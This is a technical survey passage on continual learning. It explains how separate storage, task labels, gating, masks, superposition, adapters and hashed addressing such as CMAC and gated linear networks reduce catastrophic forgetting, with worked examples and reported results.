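Training on one input can change the output on another only through parameters that affect both. Separate storage reduces this overlap by keeping many of the parameters in a table of memory buckets, of which each input uses only a few. The scheme has three steps:

1. Compute an address. An address function a maps the context c to one or more buckets.
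2. Read the parameters in those buckets and use them to compute the output.
3. During training, update only those buckets.

Let M[j] be the parameters in bucket j, and let G stand for the rest of the network. The output and the training step are then

$$f(x,c)=G\big(x,\{M[j]:j\in a(c)\}\big),\qquad M[j]\leftarrow M[j]-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial M[j]}\ \text{ for } j\in a(c)$$

With plain gradient descent, the third step happens automatically. A bucket that the network didn't read has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero.

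In the two-weight network of the previous section, training on task B lowered the output on task A from 1 to 0.5. Suppose instead that each task has its own pair of weights, selected by a task label. Training on A moves its pair to (0.5, 0.5). B's pair starts at (0, 0), which already gives the correct output of 0, and changing B's pair can't affect the output on A. This takes four weights instead of two, and every input needs a task label.

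### The no-change guarantee

Suppose a system has learned an old input and then trains on something else. Its output on the old input stays exactly the same if three conditions hold:

- The address function still maps the old input to the same buckets.
- Later training has not changed the contents of those buckets.
- All the other parameters between the input and the output are frozen.

When each context has separate storage, later training doesn't change the system's outputs for inputs from an old context, because the system repeats the same calculation with the same numbers. This holds for any new task and any amount of later training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does not guarantee this, because it only penalizes changes to important weights.

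Wu states the guarantee for a language model with a table in which the last two or three tokens select the row. Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so later training has to leave unchanged every row the model has read so far in the text. If it changes the row selected at the third token of an old text, the model's output can change at that token and every later one, even with all the other layers frozen.

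Some common training methods break the second condition. Weight decay shrinks every weight at each step, whether or not the network used it. If it shrinks them by 0.1% per step, an unread bucket keeps 37% of its value after 1,000 steps. Momentum, which averages recent gradients, can keep changing a bucket for several steps after the network last read it. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, first trained their memory with AdamW, an optimiser that uses both, and saw less forgetting when they switched to plain gradient descent. Wu kept Adam, a related optimiser, but turned off weight decay and cleared the stored averages before each task.

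Addressed memory also fits the formula for interference in a linear network, where a training step on one example changes the output on another in proportion to the dot product of their inputs. *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) treats a row's address as a vector with a 1 in that row's position and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if they select the same row and 0 if they don't, so writing to one row doesn't change the others. In the same paper, the original table stays fixed and all changes are stored in a separate patch, which the model adds to the table when it reads a row. Clearing the patch restores the original model.

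### The loss of generalisation

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines transfer between two examples as a positive dot product of their gradients, and interference as a negative one. When two examples use entirely different parameters, the dot product is zero, so there is neither transfer nor interference.

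A table with one bucket per input is the extreme case of separate storage. Suppose a table predicts the price of a flat from its floor area and has a separate bucket for each whole number of square metres. Learning the price of a 50-square-metre flat never overwrites the price of a 51-square-metre one, but it doesn't help estimate that price either.

Riemer and colleagues object to methods that simply minimise the sharing of parameters between tasks, because a continual learner doesn't know what it will have to learn next, and parameters it keeps separate today can't help with related tasks later. The researchers prefer systems that learn when to share. Their method needs no task labels. It shares all the weights and replays old examples in a way that encourages the gradients of different examples to point in similar directions.

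Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, show that sharing weights across contexts can let a network handle combinations it was not trained on. Their network had seven groups of inputs and seven groups of outputs. For each example, the context switched on one input pathway and one output pathway, while all the combinations shared the weights between the two pathways. The researchers trained each input group with only four of the output groups, or 28 of the 49 combinations, and the network then performed perfectly on the other 21.

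If every combination had its own weights, those 21 would have had no training. But the task was ideal for sharing weights, because every combination required the same underlying mapping and training mixed the combinations instead of taking them in sequence.

The dot product describes only one small training step, and it is less consistently related to performance on new data after a full training run. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) compares supervised learning with temporal-difference learning, in which a network learns to predict future rewards partly from its own later predictions. Low interference went with a larger gap between training and test performance in temporal-difference learning, as it would if the network were memorising, but with a smaller gap in supervised learning. Low interference alone therefore does not show that a network generalises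 badly.

### Partial overlap in Albus's CMAC

A compromise is to let similar inputs share some buckets and dissimilar inputs share none. *A New Approach to Manipulator Control* (Albus, 1975) describes such a memory for robot arms. An arm's controller must convert many measurements, such as the position and speed of each joint, into a signal for each motor. Albus's system looks up the signal in a table instead of solving equations. He named it CMAC, for Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller, because he based it on a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement.

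Albus identified shared storage as the source of both the useful effect, which he called "generalization", and the harmful one, which he called "learning interference", 14 years before McCloskey and Cohen's experiment. A motor usually needs nearly the same signal in two nearly identical situations, but may need unrelated signals in two very different ones. The overlap in storage between two inputs should therefore shrink as the inputs get further apart.

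In his one-dimensional example, the input is a whole number from 1 to 9, and there are 12 memory cells. Each input selects four consecutive cells, starting with the cell of the same number, so input 1 selects cells 1 to 4 and input 9 selects cells 9 to 12. The output is the sum of the values in those four cells. Inputs that differ by 1 share three cells, those that differ by 2 share two, those that differ by 3 share one, and inputs further apart share none.

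Suppose every cell starts at zero and the system learns that input 3 should give 8. It divides the error equally among the four selected cells, so cells 3 to 6 each rise to 2. The first row of the table below gives the resulting outputs. The other two rows give the outputs if the system next learns either that input 5 should give 0 or that input 7 should give 4.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
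|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning 3 → 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Then learning 5 → 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Or then learning 7 → 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Inputs 3 and 5 share two cells, so training on 5 lowers the output for 3 from 8 to 6. Training on 7 leaves the output for 3 at 8 because the two inputs share no cells. The system also produces reasonable outputs for untrained inputs between 3 and 7.

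Retraining on input 3 restores its output but raises the output for input 5 to 1. Correcting that lowers the output for input 3 by 0.5, and each further correction disturbs the other input's output half as much as the last. Repeated training therefore stores the difference between the two outputs in the cells that the inputs don't share. *On the convergence of the Albus perceptron* proves that CMAC's learning scheme converges.

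With two input variables, the cells become squares on overlapping grids. For example, four grids can cover the same plane, each with squares four units wide and each shifted diagonally by one unit from the one before. An input falls in one square of each grid, and the output is the sum of the numbers stored in those four squares. Nearby points usually share several squares, but the overlap doesn't depend only on distance. The points (1, 1) and (4, 4) are as far apart as (2, 4) and (5, 1), but only the first pair shares a square.

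The designer can make the grids finer for variables that matter more. An elbow motor, for example, depends more on the elbow's position than on the wrist's. But the designer must then decide in advance which inputs should share storage.

More variables require far more cells. Ten measurements, each with 30 distinguishable values, have 30<sup>10</sup> combinations, or about 590 trillion. Albus therefore gives each cell a name in a huge virtual table and uses a hash function to map the names to a much smaller physical memory. In one example, a cell's 12-bit name selects one of 4,096 entries in a fixed list of random numbers from 0 to 15, and the selected number is the cell's address in a 16-cell memory.

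Hashing causes collisions, so unrelated inputs sometimes share a cell. Albus thought these collisions were negligible in CMAC. In a memory of 2,000 cells, with 20 per input, two unrelated inputs will share at most one cell about 98% of the time, and each cell contributes only about 5% of the output. Repeated training corrects the remaining errors in the same way as other interference. But that correction requires both inputs to keep recurring, which doesn't happen in sequential training, so the small errors from collisions remain and can add up as the system learns more.

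CMAC can also use a task label, because Albus treats a command such as "reach" or "slap" as one more input variable. If the values for two commands are far enough apart, they select different cells, apart from hash collisions, so the same joint position can produce different movements. In a later article, also titled *A New Approach to Manipulator Control*, Albus describes the command as selecting a region of memory.

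### Sources of context and types of address function

The choice of context determines what a system needs at test time and which inputs will share storage.

| Context | How it selects a bucket | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A given label | Each task has its own bucket | Someone has to supply the label at test time |
| The input | Each region of possible inputs has its own buckets | Similar inputs may need different outputs |
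| Recent words | Each short word sequence has its own row | Unrelated texts can contain the same sequence |
| An inferred task | The system guesses the task and uses its bucket | The guess can be wrong |

A system can infer the task more accurately when the tasks look more different. Cheng (2026) tested this in *Context Channel Capacity* with hypernetworks, which generate the weights of another network. The context was the average and variance of the pixels in a batch of images. On split MNIST, accuracy was about 99% with either this context or a given task label. On CIFAR-10, divided into five tasks of two classes each, accuracy was 54.4% with the pixel statistics and 77.7% with a given label. The pixel statistics of different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.995.

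Cheng then used the gradient that each batch would produce on a shared set of weights. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 77.0%, but computing the gradient required the correct answers for some examples from the task. When the network's own guesses replaced the correct answers, the gradients for different tasks were almost the same. All these methods also assume that the images in a batch come from the same task.

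The address function can be fixed or learned. A fixed function of the raw input, such as a hash of the last two words, always gives the same address for the same input, so it meets the first condition of the guarantee. But it can give different addresses to phrases with the same meaning. "The capital of France" and "France's capital" share no two-word sequence, so a fact stored under one may be missing under the other. Some fixed functions preserve similarity between inputs, including CMAC's grids and the random dividing planes of gated linear networks.

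Lin and colleagues use a learned address function. They replaced one feed-forward layer of a language model with a table of a million slots, each with a learned key and a value. The model computes a query from its hidden state, finds the keys that best match it, and adds up their values, weighted by how well each key matches. Texts with similar hidden states can therefore share slots even if their wording differs. However, if later training changes the keys or the earlier layers, the model may look up an old text in the wrong slots, even though the right ones still hold its facts. Lin and colleagues avoid this during fine-tuning by training only the values.

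Training every slot that the new text used still led to forgetting. Some slots probably serve general purposes such as grammar, so old and new texts both need them. Even when each input uses only a few parameters, old and new inputs must use different ones to guarantee that nothing is overwritten.

### Context Channel Capacity

Cheng's experiments are part of a more ambitious argument: that the amount of information the context carries into the parameters sets a minimum on forgetting. Let θ(c) be the parameters that a system uses in context c. Its context channel capacity is

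$$C_{\text{ctx}}=\max_{P(c)} I\big(c;\theta(c)\big)$$

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another, and the maximum is over all probability distributions of contexts. A system that uses the same parameters in every context has a capacity of zero. One that selects among five buckets has a capacity of log<sub>2</sub> 5, or 2.32 bits, which equals H(T), the information needed to identify one of five equally likely tasks.

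Cheng's main theorem is that average forgetting satisfies

$$\overline{\mathrm{Fgt}}\ \ge\ \max\left(0,\,1-\frac{C_{\text{ctx}}}{H(T)}\right)\overline{\mathrm{Fgt}}_{\max}$$

where Fgt<sub>max</sub> is the forgetting of a system that remembers only the latest task. With five tasks and a one-bit context, forgetting would have to be at least 57% of the maximum. With no context it would have to be at the maximum, whatever the learning algorithm.

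In the proof, an observer tries to identify the task from the parameters that the system is using. These parameters can't contain more information about the task than the context provided. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then sets a minimum on how often the observer must fail. The last step assumes that each time the observer fails, the system has the wrong parameters for the task and performs at about chance level.

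The argument has two errors. The proof drops the "−1" in Fano's inequality on the way to the final formula, which makes the claim stronger than the inequality allows. For five tasks and no context, the inequality gives a minimum failure rate of 66%, not 100%. Even random guessing would identify the task correctly a fifth of the time.

The assumption about wrong parameters is the more serious problem, because one set of parameters can be right for every task. An ordinary network trained on all of split MNIST at once classifies more than 98% of the digits correctly. Its parameters don't indicate which pair a given image comes from, but they don't have to, because the network also receives the image.

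Cheng's own results contradict the theorem. They are averages over four random seeds on split MNIST with ten possible answers. The last column shows how far accuracy fell when the system received the context for the wrong task.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Loss with wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.7% | 97.1% | 0 |
| EWC | 18.9% | 97.6% | 0 |
| Learning without forgetting | 24.2% | 54.8% | 0 |
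| Replay | 85.9% | 12.5% | 0 |
| CFlow | 92.4% | 6.1% | 0 |
| Hypernetwork, given label | 98.8% | 0% | 97.6 points |
| Hypernetwork, inferred task | 98.9% | 0% | 95.2 points |

Cheng assigns a capacity of zero to the first five methods, so each should forget about 97%. Replay, which stored 200 images from each earlier task (a fifth of the training data), forgot only 12.5%. Cheng attributes this to replay breaking the rule that a continual learner sees only the current task's data, but the theorem's proof doesn't depend on that rule. Learning without forgetting, which stores no old data and instead penalises changes in the network's outputs, also forgot far less than the theorem requires.

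The hypernetworks' perfect scores are not evidence about overwriting either. Cheng trained them on all five tasks together, choosing a task at random in each round, so they never had to learn the tasks in sequence.

The wrong-context test is more useful than the theorem because it shows whether a system uses its context. CFlow, which adjusts a shared set of starting weights for each task, received a context of 32 numbers alongside 4,842 weights. Giving it the wrong context made no difference, so the context can't explain its good results. The hypernetwork that was given a label did depend on its context, and its accuracy fell to 1.2% when the label was wrong.

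Selecting among K separate buckets takes log<sub>2</sub> K bits of context. If the context has only two possible values and each selects one bucket, at least three of five tasks must share a bucket. Whether those three overwrite one another depends on whether a single set of parameters can serve them all, and on whether training revisits the earlier tasks.

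## How well does separation work when the system is told which task it faces?

When every input comes with a task label, the address function is a list that matches labels to buckets, so routing errors can't happen. Forgetting can be exactly zero, because a separate network for each task meets every condition of the no-change guarantee. But Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's separate networks for rotated digits averaged only 56% accuracy despite having no forgetting, since each was small and trained on only one task's data. The harder problem is to prevent forgetting while still using what the system learned from earlier tasks.

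### Progressive networks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, add a new network for each task and connect it to the old ones. They call each network a column. The first column trains on task 1, and then its weights freeze. Task 2 gets a second column with random starting weights. Each layer of the new column receives the output of the layer below it, as usual, and also the output of the corresponding layer in the frozen column. With k columns, layer i of the newest one computes

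$$h_{k,i}=f\Big(W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1}+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}U_{k,j,i}\,h_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

Here h<sub>k,i</sub> is the activations of layer i in column k, W contains the new column's own weights, U contains the weights on the connections from older columns, and f is the usual nonlinear function. Training changes only the newest column's W and U, and connections run only from old columns to new ones, so the old columns' outputs stay exactly the same.

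Since forgetting was impossible, the experiments tested whether the old columns helped with new tasks. The networks learned to play games by reinforcement learning. The team averaged each network's score over all of training, so both faster learning and better final play raised the average. They then divided it by the score of a network trained only on the new game. The table gives the mean ratio, with the median in brackets.

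| Method | Variants of Pong | Other Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole old network | 181% (160%) | 133% (110%) | 235% (112%) |
| Two columns | 209% (169%) | 132% (112%) | 491% (115%) |
| Two columns, the old one random | 134% (131%) | 96% (95%) | 185% (108%) |

Two columns did about as well as fine-tuning or better, and the network could still play the old game. The last row controls for the network's larger size and suggests that most of the benefit came from what the old column had learned. A few very large gains account for most of the 491% for mazes, as the median shows.

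Old columns helped with eight of twelve Atari games and hurt with two. The worst results came when the new column relied entirely on the old columns' visual features.

*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) applies the same design to robot skills and tries to limit this harm. It multiplies the input from each old column by a learned gate between 0 and 1, which can block input from an unrelated skill. It also replaces each full matrix of connections with two thin ones, as LoRA does. With 256-unit layers and a rank of 8, this reduces 65,536 weights to 4,096. The reduction matters because the number of connections between columns grows with the square of the number of tasks.

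### PackNet

A trained network usually has many weights it could do without. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, give these spare weights to later tasks:

1. Train the network on the first task.
2. In each layer, set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights to zero. This is called pruning.
3. Retrain the remaining weights briefly to recover the lost accuracy, then freeze them.
4. Train the zeroed weights on the next task. The frozen weights still take part in the calculation but don't change.
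5. Prune and retrain the new task's weights in the same way, and repeat.

The system records which task each weight belongs to. To perform task 2, it uses the weights of tasks 1 and 2 and sets those of later tasks to zero. Otherwise, the weights added for task 3 would change the outputs for tasks 1 and 2.

Mallya and Lazebnik began with VGG-16, an image network trained on ImageNet that has about 134 million weights below its output layer. They pruned half of these weights, which freed 67 million for the second task. They trained all 67 million on that task and kept a quarter, or 16.75 million, which left about 50 million for the third. Each task also had its own output layer.

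The next table shows error rates after the network learned to identify bird species, car models and flower types, with 75% of the weights pruned at each stage. Learning without Forgetting shares all the weights below the output layers.

| Method | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New output layers only | 28.42% | 36.76% | 56.42% | 20.50% |
| Learning without forgetting | 39.23% | 30.42% | 22.97% | 15.21% |
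| PackNet | 30.87% | 24.95% | 15.75% | 9.75% |
| A separate network for each task | 28.42% | 22.57% | 13.97% | 8.65% |

PackNet's error on ImageNet rose by about 2.5 percentage points during the first pruning and never rose again. The designer chooses how much accuracy to give up before the next task arrives, so the loss on old tasks is predictable. Later tasks have fewer free weights to use, which raises their error. In a version that first pruned 50% of the weights, the error on cars was 16.0% when cars were the first of the three new tasks and 19.9% when they were the last.

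### Random gating

Choosing each task's weights at random in advance avoids the pruning. In *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) switch off a random 80% of the hidden units for each task, multiplying their activity by zero whenever the network trains or is tested on that task. The selection for each task stays fixed, but different tasks can share active units.

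Their main test was a sequence of 100 permuted-MNIST tasks. The network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 2,000 units and ten output units, which every task shared. It trained for 20 epochs on each task and could reach 98.5% accuracy on any single task. With no protection, its average accuracy on the tasks learned so far fell to 52.5% after ten tasks and 19.1% after 100. With gating alone, the average was 97.1% after ten tasks and 61.4% after 100.

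The team also tested EWC and synaptic intelligence (SI), two methods that penalize changes to important weights. SI estimates each weight's importance during training from how the weight's changes relate to the gradient of the loss. This table gives average accuracy after 100 tasks.

| What the team added to the penalty | With EWC | With SI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.8% | 82.3% |
| The task label, as an extra input | 87.3% | 89.6% |
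| The label and five separate subnetworks | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Random gating | 95.4% | 95.4% |

Gating combined with either penalty, EWC or SI, lost only about three points compared with learning a single task. But EWC and SI had no task label when used alone, and adding the label to the input produced more than half of the improvement. Comparing gating plus a penalty with the penalty alone therefore overstates the benefit of separate units.

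*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) calls it surprising that gating alone does worse than SI. The arithmetic makes it less surprising. A weight between the two hidden layers can change only if the units at both of its ends are active. With 20% of units active, each task uses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of these weights, or about 160,000 out of 4 million. The chance that a later task leaves a given weight alone is 0.96, so for a weight used by the first task

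$$P(\text{untouched after 9 more tasks})=0.96^{9}\approx 69\%,\qquad P(\text{untouched after 99})=0.96^{99}\approx 2\%$$

The other weights, which come from the input or lead to the output, are more likely to be overwritten because gating affects only one of their ends. Each task uses 20% of them. The chance that none of nine later tasks uses a given one is 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or 13%, and with 99 later tasks it is practically zero. Tasks learned later keep more of their weights because fewer tasks follow them. Averaged over all 100 tasks, about 25% of a task's weights between the hidden layers and 5% of its other weights are still untouched at the end.

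The penalties protect the weights that tasks share, but importance adds up over tasks, so more and more weights become hard to change and the network learns each new task less well. Gating leaves many weights that few earlier tasks have used, and the network can change those freely. When Masse and colleagues trained on the 100th task, the weights between the hidden layers moved nearly seven times as far with gating and SI as with SI alone. But when they scaled each change by the weight's importance, the total with gating and SI was a sixth of the total with SI alone.

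Switching off between 80% and 87% of the units worked best. Switching off more reduces the overlap between tasks but leaves each task a smaller network. After 500 tasks, gating combined with synaptic intelligence (SI) still averaged 90.7% accuracy, compared with 54.9% for SI alone.

The results on ImageNet depended on the output layer. The team shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and split the 1,000 classes into 100 tasks of ten. A network that only had to learn the current task averaged 56.5%. When all the tasks shared ten output units, so that the same unit meant a different class in each task, EWC alone scored 11.6%, gating alone 28.1% and the two together 52.4%. When every class had its own output unit and the task label switched off the other 990, EWC needed no gating of the hidden layers to reach 54.9%. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, a separate output layer for each task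 is itself a simple kind of separate storage.

Gating helped more on 20 tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments, some of which require opposite responses to the same input. For example, one task requires the network to respond in the direction that dots are moving, and another requires the opposite direction. A recurrent network, which processes its input step by step and carries information forward, averaged 80.0% with SI and a label, and 98.2% with SI and gating. Its score on the worst task rose from 43.1% to 92.9%.

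### Learning the gates

Random gates are chosen without regard to what a task requires. A network can instead learn its gates, but learned gates aren't necessarily better. Masse and colleagues tested a method that learns them, called hard attention to the task, and it reached 93.0% on the 100 permutations. Random gating with SI reached 95.8% after the same amount of training.

*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating and exponentially decaying task signals* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler rule, proposed as a model of how people learn. The network classified images of a blurred spot by the spot's horizontal position in one task and its vertical position in the other. Two extra inputs gave the task label, (1, 0) or (0, 1). When the tasks alternated, ordinary training used this label to assign some hidden units to each task. When the network was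 trained on the first task and then only on the second, it did not use the label and applied the second task's rule to the first.

The researchers first set the gates by hand, giving each hidden unit a positive weight from one task's label and a negative weight from the other's. These units output zero whenever their total input is negative, so each one was active mainly in one task, which was enough to prevent forgetting.

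To learn the same weights, they added a Hebbian step after each step of gradient descent. Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between units that are active together. The version they used, Oja's rule, also keeps the weights from growing without limit:

$$\Delta w=\eta\,y\,(x-y\,w)$$

Let x be the input, w the weights and y = w · x the unit's output. Subtracting the average label, (0.5, 0.5), turns the two labels into (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Suppose a unit starts with label weights of (0.4, 0.2) and receives no other input. Its output is 0.1 for the first label and −0.1 for the second. In both cases y times x is (0.05, −0.05), so both tasks raise the first weight and lower the second. The weights end up with opposite signs, as the hand-set gates required.

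With this rule, accuracy on the first task stayed at its maximum after the network had learned the second. A network can therefore learn its gates during sequential training, without anyone assigning units to tasks, though it still needs the task label. The method required a careful balance between the two learning rates, and the network forgot more when it trained longer on each task. The test also involved only two tasks, which is much easier than 100.

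The evidence that people learn this way is less direct. In an earlier experiment, people learned which trees would grow in each of two gardens, where leaves were the clue in one and branches in the other. They did better on a final test if they had practised one garden at a time. An ordinary network shows the opposite pattern. Flesch and colleagues reproduced the human pattern by combining the Hebbian step with a "sluggish" task label, which carried over from previous trials and so blurred the two tasks when they alternated. The match covers several kinds of error, but it comes from one experiment, and other mechanisms might produce it too.

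### Supermasks

A system can leave its weights untrained instead of protecting trained ones. In *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020), Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues start with a network of random weights and never change them. For each task, they learn only a mask that keeps some connections and removes the rest.

Different masks can make the same weights compute different functions. If a unit's four weights are 1, −1, 1 and −1, keeping the first and third gives x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>3</sub>, while keeping the second and third gives x<sub>3</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>. A network with n connections has 2<sup>n</sup> possible masks, and some of them make the network perform well on difficult tasks.

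*A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) describes how a system can find a mask for each task, which selects the connections the network uses. The system gives every connection a trainable score and runs the network with only the connections whose scores are in the top p%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, and the task label later retrieves the finished mask. Learning a new mask changes neither the old masks nor the weights they share, so it can't overwrite what the system learned earlier.

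Wortsman and colleagues split ImageNet at random into 100 tasks of ten classes and used a standard image network, ResNet-50. When the system was told the task, supermasks averaged 89.58% accuracy, compared with 92.55% for a separately trained network for each task. BatchEnsemble, which trains shared weights on the first task and then only rescales them for later ones, reached 81.50%. These figures are much higher than Masse's on ImageNet, partly because Wortsman and colleagues did not shrink the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels.

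Because the weights are fixed, later tasks can benefit from earlier ones mainly through the masks. On CIFAR-100, starting each new mask from the average of the earlier ones improved accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues also got the method to work without task labels on 2,500 permuted-MNIST tasks, by inferring the right mask from the network's confidence.

### Parameter superposition

In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) let every task change every weight. They separate the tasks by giving each one a key that transforms the input before it reaches the weights. In the simplest version, the key is a random list of 1s and −1s, one for each input to a layer, so it flips the signs of about half the inputs.

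For example, one unit with four inputs might store weights for two tasks. Task 1 needs the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and has the key (1, 1, 1, 1). Task 2 needs (2, 2, 2, 2) and has the key (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying each set of weights by its key and adding the results gives a single stored set, (3, −1, 3, −1). For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), task 1 should output 4 and task 2 should output 8. Multiplying the input by task 1's key leaves it unchanged, and the stored weights give 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 4. Multiplying it by task 2's key gives (1, −1, 1, −1), and the stored weights then give 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 8.

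Retrieval isn't always exact. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), task 1 should output 3, but the stored weights give 5. In general, if c<sub>k</sub> is the key for task k and ⊙ means multiplying element by element,

$$W(c_k\odot x)=W_kx+\sum_{s\ne k}W_s(c_s\odot c_k\odot x)$$

The first term is the correct output, and the second is noise from the other tasks. Because the signs in the keys are random, much of the noise cancels, especially in wider layers. Under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the noise divided by the square of the correct output is about (K − 1)/M for K tasks and M inputs. With 50 tasks, the typical noise is about 62% of the correct output in a layer with 128 inputs and about 15% in one with 2,048.

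The interference formula for linear networks applies here too. The keys make inputs from different tasks nearly perpendicular, so their dot products are small. No part of the memory is reserved for a single task, and the method does not guarantee that old outputs stay the same.

The experimental results match the analysis. After 50 permuted-MNIST tasks, a network with hidden layers of 2,048 units lost almost none of its accuracy on the first task, while narrower networks lost more. Average accuracy on the last ten tasks was 97.6% with sign-flipping keys and 61.8% for an ordinary network. But earlier published results for EWC and SI were 97.0% and 97.2%, so this measure hardly distinguishes these three methods. It is also lenient, because the network learned at most nine more tasks after each of those ten.

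Superposition also worked when the output classes changed between tasks. Cheung and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and then on four sets of ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely fell when the network used keys and a single output layer. An ordinary network lost much more accuracy, even with a separate output layer for each task.

### One adapter per task

In one experiment, Mallya and Lazebnik kept only 5% of VGG-16's weights for the car task, and the error on that task rose by just two points. A network that has already learned a lot needs few changes for a new task. LoRA takes advantage of this by freezing the large pretrained model, which all tasks share, and adding a pair of thin matrices for each task t. The task label selects the pair, and a layer then computes with W + B<sub>t</sub>A<sub>t</sub>.

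A single adapter shared by all tasks does not keep them separate. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026), which trains models to describe human movements and generate them from text, uses a shared adapter as its worst-case baseline.

Separate adapters don't guarantee fixed outputs either if other parts of the network keep training. In *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026), each task adds rank-8 adapters to the attention steps of a 12-layer transformer, and finished adapters stay fixed. But all tasks share one output layer, which keeps training. The method also discourages new adapters from changing a layer's output in the same directions as old ones, but the paper states that this doesn't guarantee that the network won't forget.

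Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026) questioned whether every task needs its own adapter. In *When One Adapter Speaks for Many*, they found that adapters trained on different tasks overlap heavily and that an earlier adapter can often be reused for a later task. Their method learns during training whether to add an adapter or reuse old ones. It cut the number of active adapters by 20–70% and matched or exceeded the best existing results on standard benchmarks. These tasks therefore did not need complete separation, probably because they all built on the same pretrained features.

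*JumpLoRA* (Dragomir, Pintilie and colleagues, 2026) instead separates tasks within the adapters. Learned thresholds set many of each adapter's entries to exactly zero, so adapters for different tasks overlap less. This improved existing methods that add up the contributions of successive adapters.

Adding up all the adapters removes the need for a task label, but it lets irrelevant adapters distort the output, as *Latent-LoRA* (2026) points out. Its system also needs no label, but selects one adapter per input by comparing the input text with statistics from each task's training data. The paper reports almost no forgetting in language models of five sizes.

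### What the label assumes

A task label selects a bucket and also narrows the possible answers. In an example from Wortsman and colleagues with five MNIST permutations, a system that must identify both the permutation and the digit chooses among 50 answers instead of ten.

Training labels mark when to freeze old weights and set aside new ones. PackNet, for example, prunes at the end of each task, so someone has to decide when the task has ended. If the label is missing at test time, PackNet can't evaluate all its tasks at once, because each one needs a different set of active weights. It would have to run the image through the network once per task and would still need a way to choose between the answers. Van de Ven and colleagues describe inferring the context as a difficult open problem.

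Labels also don't show how similar tasks are. If two tasks are almost identical but have different labels, random gating gives them no more units in common than it gives two unrelated tasks. Masse and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably doesn't help a network apply old knowledge to new tasks. They suggest that a better system would identify the current task, compare it with earlier ones and activate the parts of the network needed for both.

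Someone also has to decide how finely to divide the data. Cheung and colleagues trained a network on pictures of clothing that rotated a full turn every 1,000 training steps. One version changed the key every 100 steps and used ten keys per turn. Another changed it at every step and used 1,000. The second version forgot less than an ordinary network but did worse than the first, probably because each key received a hundredth as much training and the stored models interfered more. Accuracy improved when the researchers blended the keys of neighbouring steps, so that pictures at similar angles had similar keys.

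## How can a fixed hash of the input select the memory?

When nobody supplies a task label, a system can compute the address from the input. Albus's CMAC does this with overlapping grids. DeepMind researchers introduced gated linear networks in 2017. These use random planes, which suit inputs with hundreds of components, such as images. The rule that turns an input into an address stays fixed as the network learns, so the same input always selects the same weights.

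### From file compression to gated linear networks

The design descends from PAQ, a family of programs that compress files. A PAQ program predicts each bit of a file from the bits before it. If it gave the correct value a probability of p, it can store that bit in about −log<sub>2</sub> p binary digits, which is 0.15 for a probability of 0.9 and 3.3 for 0.1. The decompressor repeats the same predictions and learning as it reconstructs the file, so the compressed file doesn't have to contain the weights, but the program has to learn well from a single pass.

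*Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (Veness, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to a neural compressor that Matthew Mahoney published in 2000. The compressor divided each layer's units into groups and used a hash function to select one unit from each group. Because only the selected units took part in the calculation, the program ran several orders of magnitude faster. Each unit adjusted its weights with a local rule instead of backpropagation. Later PAQ programs used a similar network to combine the predictions of many simple models.

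Mahoney selected units to make the network faster. Veness and colleagues show that PAQ's networks are a special case of a gated linear network, and that selecting units also lets the network represent functions it otherwise couldn't.

### How each neuron predicts and learns

In a gated linear network, each unit, or neuron, has a table of weight vectors instead of just one. A hash of the input x gives an address s(x), which selects one vector from the table. Every neuron in every layer predicts the final answer, such as whether an image shows a 3. To do this it combines the predictions q of the layer below, which in the first layer are just the input's values scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

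$$p=\sigma\big(w_{s(x)}\cdot\mathrm{logit}(q)\big),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},\qquad \mathrm{logit}(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the correct answer is y, either 0 or 1, the neuron then updates only the selected vector:

$$w_{s(x)}\leftarrow w_{s(x)}-\eta\,(p-y)\,\mathrm{logit}(q)$$

It also limits each weight to a fixed range.

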